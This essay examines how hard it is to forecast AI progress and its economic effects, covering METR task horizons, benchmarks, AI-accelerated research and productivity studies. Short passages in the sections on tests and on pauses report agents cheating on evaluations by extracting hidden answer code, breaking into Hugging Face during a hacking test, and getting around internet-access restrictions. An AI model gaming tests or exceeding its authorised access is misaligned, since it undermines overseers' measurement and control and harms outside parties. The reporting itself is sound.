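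Suppose that each year spending grows by a factor of 1.5 to 3, computing per dollar by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, and efficiency by a factor of 3 to 16. The first two ranges are only illustrative. Effective compute, the product of the three, would then grow about 6-fold a year at the low end and 72-fold at the high end. A tenfold increase would take about 16 months at the low rate and a little over six months at the high rate. After two years, the total increase would be about 34-fold at the low rate and 5,200-fold at the high rate.

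The three factors are not independent, because better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. If the factors were independent, all three would be unlikely to sit at the same end of their ranges, and the gap between a low and a high year would be about sixfold instead of twelvefold.

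Todd shows that this apparent acceleration could happen without any company's growth rate rising. OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold, so total revenue grows faster as Anthropic's share rises. If a company with revenue of 10 grows 3.5-fold every year and another with revenue of 1 grows 10-fold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. A forecaster who extrapolates total revenue has to guess whether Anthropic can keep growing at its old rate once it is the larger company.

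Multiplying the inputs also assumes that they will all be available at the same time. Chips can't train models without electricity, and building a power station or getting a grid connection can take years longer than getting chips. When one input is scarce, spending more on the others mostly raises their prices.

Even a single company's progress in pre-training can be very uneven. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI published the pre-training loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then fell sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 must therefore have come from reasoning and other work after pre-training. The plateau may be partly an artefact, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into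 tokens during this period and tested the models on a small amount of text. If it is real, a forecaster who extrapolated from the plateau in late 2025 would have missed the improvement that followed.

### METR's task horizon

Loss and effective compute mean little to most people, so many forecasts of pace use a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR has collected 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people anything from a second to more than 20 hours. For most tasks, METR hired skilled professionals to attempt the work and averaged their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

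$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big) \qquad\qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the agent's task horizon. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, found that the task horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

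A task horizon of two hours means that an agent has about an even chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours, not that it can work alone for two hours. One of the measure's main creators corrected this misreading in a METR post on its limitations (2026), and added that many readers overstate its precision. The agent usually finishes much faster than a person would. The human times also come from people who were new to the project, as a contractor would be, and an experienced employee might need far less. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a task horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

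### One starting point, three projections

In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released the previous November, a task horizon of 320 minutes. The same post gave three doubling times, which differ only in how far back the fitted series goes. With a doubling time of *d* days, the projection for one year ahead is

$$H = 320 \times 2^{365/d} \text{ minutes}$$

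| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Projection for November 2026 | Projection from the ends of the starting value's confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 10 to 44 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 20 to 84 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours | 49 to 209 hours |

The long series has more data, but it goes back to GPT-2, which could hardly do these tasks at all. The short series reflects current methods better, but forecasters using it could mistake a burst of progress for a trend. No statistical test can show which series will give the better forecast, because that depends on whether the next year will resemble the last two years or the last seven.

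The choice of tasks matters almost as much as the choice of period. Before METR added 73 tasks to its suite and removed 15, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which gives 54 hours from the same starting point instead of 92. In March METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made the curves too shallow and so raised the values for recent models. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, by METR (2026), reports that the correction lowered those values by up to 20%. A full 20% reduction for Opus 4.5 would lower the projections to about 16, 29 and 73 hours, so the choice of period still matters far more than the correction.

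Claude Opus 4.6 came out in early February 2026, about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. The three projections for that date were roughly 7, 8 and 9 hours, but METR measured 11 hours 59 minutes. About 15% of the tasks are public, and on the private ones alone Opus 4.6 reached 7 hours 11 minutes, which fits the slowest projection. Nearly all of the gap between the two measurements came from a few public tasks in AI research engineering. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the gap arose because a handful of tasks can affect the result so much.

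In May METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything higher. All three projections for November were above that limit, so the task suite used to produce them could not have shown which was right.

Some of the error comes from the figures for how long tasks take people. METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and estimated the rest, and it found that a fifth of such estimates are off by more than a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, recalculates the results with this kind of uncertainty included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the task horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. These results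 support the trend, as long as the errors are no worse for long tasks than for short ones.

Better results can also lower a model's measured task horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% success at a shorter task length.

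Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether equal multiples of human time are equally hard for AI. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for models than shorter ones. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. This might explain some of the rapid growth between GPT-4, whose time horizon was about 3.5 minutes, and the models of early 2025. It cannot explain the growth over the following year, when the leading time horizon rose from 60 minutes to about 12 hours, because that entire rise was above the 2-to-30-minute range.

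### Tests that run out

A single estimate of a model's ability can be unreliable near the limit of what a test can measure, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated a task horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, its usual rule, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but also removed several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

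Other tests became too easy soon after they appeared. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, and Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared it saturated. The correction makes the scores hard to compare exactly, but errors in the problems could not plausibly explain such a large difference.

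ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve without instructions, lasted about half as long. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day when run with different software, which used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context. A forecast of about 63% for September would have been almost exactly right or far too low, depending on which software its resolution criterion specified.

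In both cases, the first scores were too close to zero to extrapolate from, and the last were too close to the maximum to show further progress. The period in between was shorter than the lead time of most forecasts. Anyone predicting AI in 2030 has to use either an existing test, which will probably have stopped being useful years earlier, or one that nobody has written yet.

METR responded by writing harder tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement, and finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Judgement lags behind, however. When METR asked models to design new tests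 of AI, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There may therefore be no single pace to forecast, since reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer.

### A steadier index

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems by combining many benchmarks. It uses all the scores together to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so new benchmarks can replace old ones that have become too easy. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. At that rate, GPT-5's successors would have reached about 166 by September 2026, one point below the actual score. This is only a partial test of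 the forecast, because Epoch calculated the rate from data that run to December 2025, after GPT-5's release. Even so, the result is much closer than the projections of task horizon would lead anyone to expect.

The index may also explain why the two measures agree so well on average. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's task horizon at 80% reliability. By that rule, fifteen points a year equals three doublings, or one every four months, which is also the usual recent estimate for METR's series. The two estimates are not independent evidence, because the rule comes from models that both organisations have tested.

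How steady the index looks depends partly on its units. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale, so a straight line on one scale can be a curve on another. If this is right, "progress is accelerating" is a claim about a particular scale. A 15-point rise on the index does little to help a buyer predict when a model will be able to handle insurance claims.

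The steady average also hides differences between fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have focused reinforcement learning on these fields, so Epoch warns that the acceleration may not extend to others.

### When AI does the research

Projecting any of these trends forward assumes that whatever drives progress will keep growing as it has. Progress could speed up if AI does more of the research itself, because better models would then help produce their successors sooner. The laboratories have published figures that suggest this has begun. Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimates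 that its agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

These are measures of how much work agents do, but a forecast depends on how much faster the models improve as a result. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic trying to estimate this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

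The range of possible speed-ups alone makes a large difference to dates. An ability that would have taken 24 more months at the old pace would take about 18 months at 1.3 times that pace, 13 at 1.9 times and 8 at 3 times, if the speed-up stays the same. The speed-up could also grow as the models improve, or disappear if researchers run into something that AI can't speed up. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident.

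Outsiders can't check much of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. The two organisations also differ on where Anthropic's early-warning threshold lies. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

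Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express. METR treated this as very weak evidence, as METR (2026) had treated an earlier staff survey in May, partly because of its sample size and framing. But a twelvefold gain on some tasks is compatible with a doubling overall. If AI speeds up a share *s* of the work 12-fold and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

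$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/12}$$

Even if AI did 55% of the work instantly, the work as a whole would go only 2.2 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 45%. Further acceleration depends mainly on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks, and none of the published figures measures that directly.

The evidence for acceleration also depends on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz concedes that results from the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change of pace. The estimated 1.9-fold acceleration comes from adding several unreleased models. METR also warns that Anthropic's index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that the earlier comparison period may have been unusually slow.

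Naam makes the strongest case that benchmarks exaggerate the pace. He used data OpenAI and Google have published on real work inside the companies to calculate the length of task their agents complete 80% of the time. The result was about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, even after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for vague instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolations from the Epoch index were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations implied.

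Part of this gap comes from how task times are defined. METR's times come from people new to a project, and Naam accepts that an expert might be up to ten times as fast, which would reduce a 33-fold difference to about threefold. The required reliability also matters. In seven months, OpenAI's agents nearly tripled their success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, but the new rate of 35% is still far below 80%. A laboratory that can run ten attempts and keep the best one already benefits from this progress, while a bank that needs each refund to be right has to wait for greater reliability.

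Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that growing spending and other inputs explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments, so the two claims do not directly conflict. METR's estimate is the better evidence about Anthropic because METR saw the internal data, but it provides little evidence of whether the whole industry has sped up.

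### Pauses and shelved releases

Developers can also choose to slow down, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. In July, during a test of hacking skills, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI paused training and most other use of its most capable models with tools. Reuters reported soon afterwards that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

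Short pauses barely affect a long trend. If task horizons double every four months, a complete two-week stop would leave them about 8% lower than they would have been, which is well within METR's margin of error. A six-month stop would leave them 65% lower. Forecasters cannot tell from earlier data which of these will happen. A single accident can cause a pause, and its length depends on how quickly engineers find a fix and how much a company fears its competitors.

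A shelved release creates a different problem, because the model still exists. OpenAI's researchers can use it to build the next one while the public charts don't change. When the successor comes out, the charts may show a sudden jump that didn't happen inside the company. Forecasts about the best public model now need different resolution criteria from forecasts about the best model in existence.

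Companies could also try to control the pace together. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading developers to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed. METR later reported that Anthropic was developing its models at about twice the old rate when he made this appeal. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed pre-training loss as a basis for common safety standards. If developers agreed to a limit, the pace of pre-training would depend on negotiations as well as chips, though a limit on loss would not cover improvements made after pre-training.

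Governments can slow AI development through a licensing rule, a ban on exporting chips or a refusal to let a data centre connect to the grid. They can also speed it up by removing such obstacles. Trends in compute reflect past decisions of this kind, but forecasters cannot use them to predict what the next government will decide.

### Ranges and scenarios

Official bodies have mostly stopped offering a single forecast. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, treats a slowdown, continued progress and a sharp acceleration as all plausible by 2030. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is more detailed and describes five futures on three paths. In 2030, AI outperforms people at a minority of intellectual tasks if progress slows, matches most people at most intellectual tasks if progress continues, and outperforms experts at virtually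 all of them if progress takes off.

The method dates from an earlier edition, which the office developed in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five factors that seemed important and uncertain, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 combinations. They removed those that contradicted themselves, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five most varied and informative. The 2026 edition has six factors because it separates job losses from adoption, since AI can spread widely without replacing many workers. Only one factor, capability, is about the pace of progress. The first two scenarios have the same slow progress but differ in how open the models are, how widely people use them and how much harm they do.

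The office gives no probability for any scenario and says that the real future will combine elements of several. Civil servants can therefore test whether a policy would work in a slowdown as well as a take-off without agreeing on which is more likely. But without probabilities, nobody can calculate a Brier score for the scenarios in 2030, and they are little help in deciding how much to spend on each possibility. A minister deciding whether to build a power station for data centres, for example, needs at least a rough idea of the odds.

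## Why the effects are hard to predict

In two of the Government Office for Science's scenarios for 2030, AI makes the same progress but the economies are very different. In one, people stay involved in most tasks, many new jobs appear and the economy booms. In the other, AI does most tasks without people, many lose their jobs, and most of the profits go abroad. A minister who knew exactly what models would be able to do would still not know which of the two to prepare for.

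Five steps lie between a benchmark score and a change in the economy. A model has to be reliable enough for the work, and someone has to build a product on it. Companies then have to adopt the product and reorganise their work around it, and the reorganised work has to produce more of something that people want. Forecasting the final effect means multiplying guesses about all five steps. If a forecaster is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 at each step, and the errors are independent, the forecast will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.5. If all five errors are in the same direction, as an optimist's might be, it will be wrong by a factor of about 7.6.

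### From a test score to a product

Leading models achieve near-perfect scores on established programming benchmarks, but evidence of their effect on programmers' productivity is mixed, according to *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026). Benchmark problems are usually short and self-contained, unlike much real work. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems still struggle to recover from basic errors in longer workflows.

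Checking the model's work can also use up most of the time it saves. Suppose a bank clerk takes ten minutes to calculate a refund, and the bank buys an agent that gets 95% of refunds right. Nobody knows which 5% are wrong, so the clerk checks them all and redoes the bad ones. If a check takes four minutes, the average refund takes 4.5 minutes of the clerk's time, a saving of 55%. If a check takes nine minutes, because the clerk has to reread the whole file, the saving is only 5%.

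Raising the agent's accuracy to 99% would save another 24 seconds per refund. But once the agent is accurate enough, the bank will stop checking its work, and the clerk will spend almost no time on each refund. How accurate it must be depends on what a wrong refund costs, what the regulator allows and how much risk the bank's managers will accept, and no benchmark measures these. The clerk's job could therefore change little over years of improvement, then change a lot after one more small improvement.

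### Faster or slower with AI

Programming is the best place to look for effects, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks on large open-source projects they knew well, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

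Participants in one small trial expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists had predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. The exact slowdown is uncertain because the trial was small, but people who had just done the work were wrong about whether AI had made them faster or slower. Surveys that ask workers how much time they save are therefore weak evidence.

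An earlier trial at Google found the opposite effect. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI cut the time 96 of the company's engineers took on a complex task by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. The two results are compatible. METR's programmers had an average of five years' experience on their own projects, which had very high standards, so they probably had less to gain from a tool that lacked their knowledge of the code.

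METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the earlier trial were 18% faster with AI (confidence interval 38% faster to 9% slower), and the 47 new ones were 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI.

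One programmer in a trial avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of AI's effect. If someone has nine two-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up and one task of this kind, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%, but a trial that includes only the nine ordinary tasks would find no saving. The more useful AI becomes, the harder it is to find people who will work without it for comparison.

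### Who uses it, and how much

At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and Bengio and colleagues report that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. In some countries over half the population uses it, but in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. It is hard to tell from these figures how much work AI does, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week counts as a weekly user.

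The US Census Bureau's survey of businesses gives a lower figure. The bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and the share that said yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 9% in mid-2025. When the bureau widened the question to any business function late that year, the share jumped to about 18%. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that it had reached 22% eight months later.

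Measured adoption therefore rose more from changing the question than from two years of actual growth. The new series is also hard to extrapolate. If the share of US firms using AI keeps rising by four percentage points every eight months, it will reach half in 2031, but if it keeps growing by the same proportion, it will get there in 2029. Neither date shows how much of the economy AI will affect, because a firm that uses AI to write one advertisement counts the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI.

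### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

Reorganising work has historically taken much longer than buying the technology. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's *General purpose technologies: "Engines of growth"?* (1995) explains part of the reason. A technology such as the semiconductor is valuable mainly because it prompts inventions in the industries that use it, and those inventions make it worth improving. But the chip maker and its customers each capture only part of the benefit of their own work, and each would rather wait for the other, so both tend to innovate too little and too late.

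Paul David, an economic historian, described the best-known case in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1899, seventeen years after Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Many owners who switched replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine, which saved little. Larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then put machines in the order the work required, in lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s, when motors supplied slightly more than half the power. Owners often had good reason to wait, because their old factories still worked and new ones were expensive.

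During such a delay, official statistics can make a useful technology look like a failure. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J on a graph. Suppose an insurer with 100 employees assigns ten of them to spend a year redesigning how it handles claims. The company handles 10% fewer claims with the same staff, so its measured productivity falls, although the ten are building something valuable. Once the new process is ready, the same 100 people handle 20% more claims than they did before the redesign, and measured productivity rises above its original level.

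The three economists applied this idea to computer hardware and software in the US. They estimated that total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed. Because of the J-curve, weak productivity statistics in AI's early years could mean that AI is not useful, or that companies are investing heavily in learning to use it.

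### A company that tried to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed this process inside one software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests, the sets of code changes that programmers submit for review. The study had records for 802 programmers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 with enough activity to study, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, reaching the company's target in the tenth month.

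The announcement had little effect. Programmers submitted somewhat more pull requests once they started using AI, and their output kept growing as they used it more. They don't seem to have just split the same work into more pull requests, because the typical pull request also got larger. However, the increase was much smaller in code begun before 2022 (12%, which could be chance) than in newer code (44%). Similarly, around 1900, factories built for steam power gained less from electricity than new factories designed for it.

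It is less clear how much of the doubling came from AI. The company didn't assign AI at random, so He and colleagues compared the change in each programmer's output after adoption with the change among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same that month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Still, even with 28 months of detailed records, researchers can't say whether the gain was nearer 14% or 46%, and a forecaster has to estimate it without any records.

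Even these figures may be too high for other companies, since this one was keen on AI and put no limit on its use. Code review also became a constraint. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise, but that measure would miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

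### More code, little more software

Customers want working software, and a pull request (a proposed change to code) is only a step towards it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured several stages of production for more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. It matched each programmer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had the tools.

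Programmers using every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, recorded 180% more commits (saved batches of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. The number of new apps also rose in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, most sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of these marketplaces. Either the extra apps were not very good, or people had not found them yet.

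Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by weak links, the stages that people still do at their old speed. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simple example shows how strict this limit is. Let *A* be the amount of code relative to the old level, keep human effort at 1, and give the two equal weight. Output is then

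$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where the exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Increasing it 2.8-fold, as with commits, raises output by 24%, and an infinite amount of code would raise it by only 26%. The weights are illustrative, but the pattern is general. Better code-writing models soon stop mattering, and further gains depend on whether AI can also test, review and release the software.

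Companies could avoid some of this delay. Demirer told Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity* that they should make teams smaller and put more resources into merging, releasing and maintaining software. The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, where the gains may be larger.

Other data show a similar gap. Daniotti and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code in the work of 160,000 programmers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the US, but the estimated rise in programmers' quarterly contributions was only 3.6%.

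### From 0.66% to the larger forecasts

Economists who use much the same evidence reach very different estimates of AI's effect on the whole economy. The lowest well-known estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025, first circulated in 2024). It relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the gain in TFP is roughly the share of the economy that a technology affects multiplied by the average cost saving there. For example, if tasks worth a tenth of GDP become 10% cheaper, TFP rises by about 1%.

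Acemoglu took from earlier research that AI could affect 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their value, and that using it would be profitable within ten years in 23% of those. Trials of AI in writing and customer support suggested an average saving of 27% in labour costs, and labour makes up 53.5% of the cost of the tasks. Over ten years, TFP therefore rises by

$$\underbrace{0.199 \times 0.23}_{4.6\%\ \text{of tasks}} \times \underbrace{0.27 \times 0.535}_{14.4\%\ \text{cost saving}} \approx 0.66\%$$

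This is less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thought even that was probably too high, because the trials covered easy tasks, so he reduced the total to 0.53%.

All the inputs are uncertain. The 23% figure, for example, comes from a study of computer vision, not of language models. The table below changes one input at a time and keeps the earlier changes. The new values are illustrative but not absurd.

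| Change | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.66% |
| AI is profitable in 80% of exposed tasks, not 23% | 2.3% |
| AI can affect 40% of tasks, not 20% | 4.6% |
| AI saves 50% of labour costs, not 27% | 8.6% |

Three changes raise the total thirteenfold while leaving the theory the same. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies Acemoglu's framework to a wider range of occupations and projects a gain of 1.5% by 2035. In 2024, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also used the framework but interpreted the studies differently. Their estimates ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points *a year*, and their median of 0.68 was about ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

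In 2023 Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of the bank Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would add almost 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth, or about 16% over a decade. They were forecasting output per worker, which rises more than TFP because companies also invest in more equipment, so their forecast is closer to the last row of the table than it looks. In a standard growth model where labour earns 60% of income, a TFP gain of 8.6% eventually raises output per worker by about 14%. Their decade also begins only after AI has been widely adopted, whereas Acemoglu's had already begun, so part of the disagreement is about when the effects will come rather than how large they will be.

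*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the calculation leaves out the most important effect, faster research. It argues that productivity growth could double if scientists in more fields can make discoveries by using more computing power. With TFP growing at 0.8% a year, that would add about 8% over a decade, more than ten times Acemoglu's total. Acemoglu leaves such discoveries out because he doubts they will have much effect within ten years. This disagreement matters more than any input in the table because faster research keeps raising output, while cheaper tasks raise it only once.

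The trials of programmers support both higher and lower values for these inputs. Models have improved a lot since Acemoglu chose his figures, which suggests that AI can now do more tasks and save more on each. But Hulten's theorem is most accurate for small changes. When AI makes one stage of production far cheaper and the other stages stay the same, these weak links keep the gain below what the formula predicts.

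### The dispute over young workers

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University analyzed payroll records for millions of US workers. After late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. In an August 2026 update, the economists put the gap at 19% but found no widespread displacement of workers in general.

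The timing fits the arrival of ChatGPT, but also a rise in interest rates and the end of a hiring boom at technology companies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to exclude such causes by comparing workers within the same company. This controls for anything that affects all of a company's workers equally, but not for a decision to stop recruiting junior programmers because borrowing had become expensive.

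In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations in Denmark and linked their answers to official records. AI chatbots had saved users about 3% of their time on average but had almost no effect on earnings or hours, with the data ruling out an average effect of more than 1% on either. However, the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before most companies had AI agents.

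Both studies could be right. A company that needs fewer people often stops hiring before it lays anyone off, so its existing staff keep their jobs and pay while recent graduates struggle to find work. A 2022 forecast that AI would reduce employment would then look right or wrong depending on whether it was checked against graduate hiring or the jobs of existing staff.

### "AI as Normal Technology" and its critics

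Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. In their view, better models do not make companies and laws change much faster. They expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a program that many US hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer reported good accuracy, but outside researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases at one hospital.

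*Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives a reason to expect a shorter delay. Today's models take a lot of work to fit into a business, but Aschenbrenner expected a later system to join a company much as a new remote employee does, by reading its documents and using its software. Companies could adopt this "drop-in remote worker" before they had finished integrating earlier models. If so, today's slow adoption is a poor guide to how quickly companies will adopt later systems. New companies could also avoid the delay of reorganising by building their work around AI from the start.

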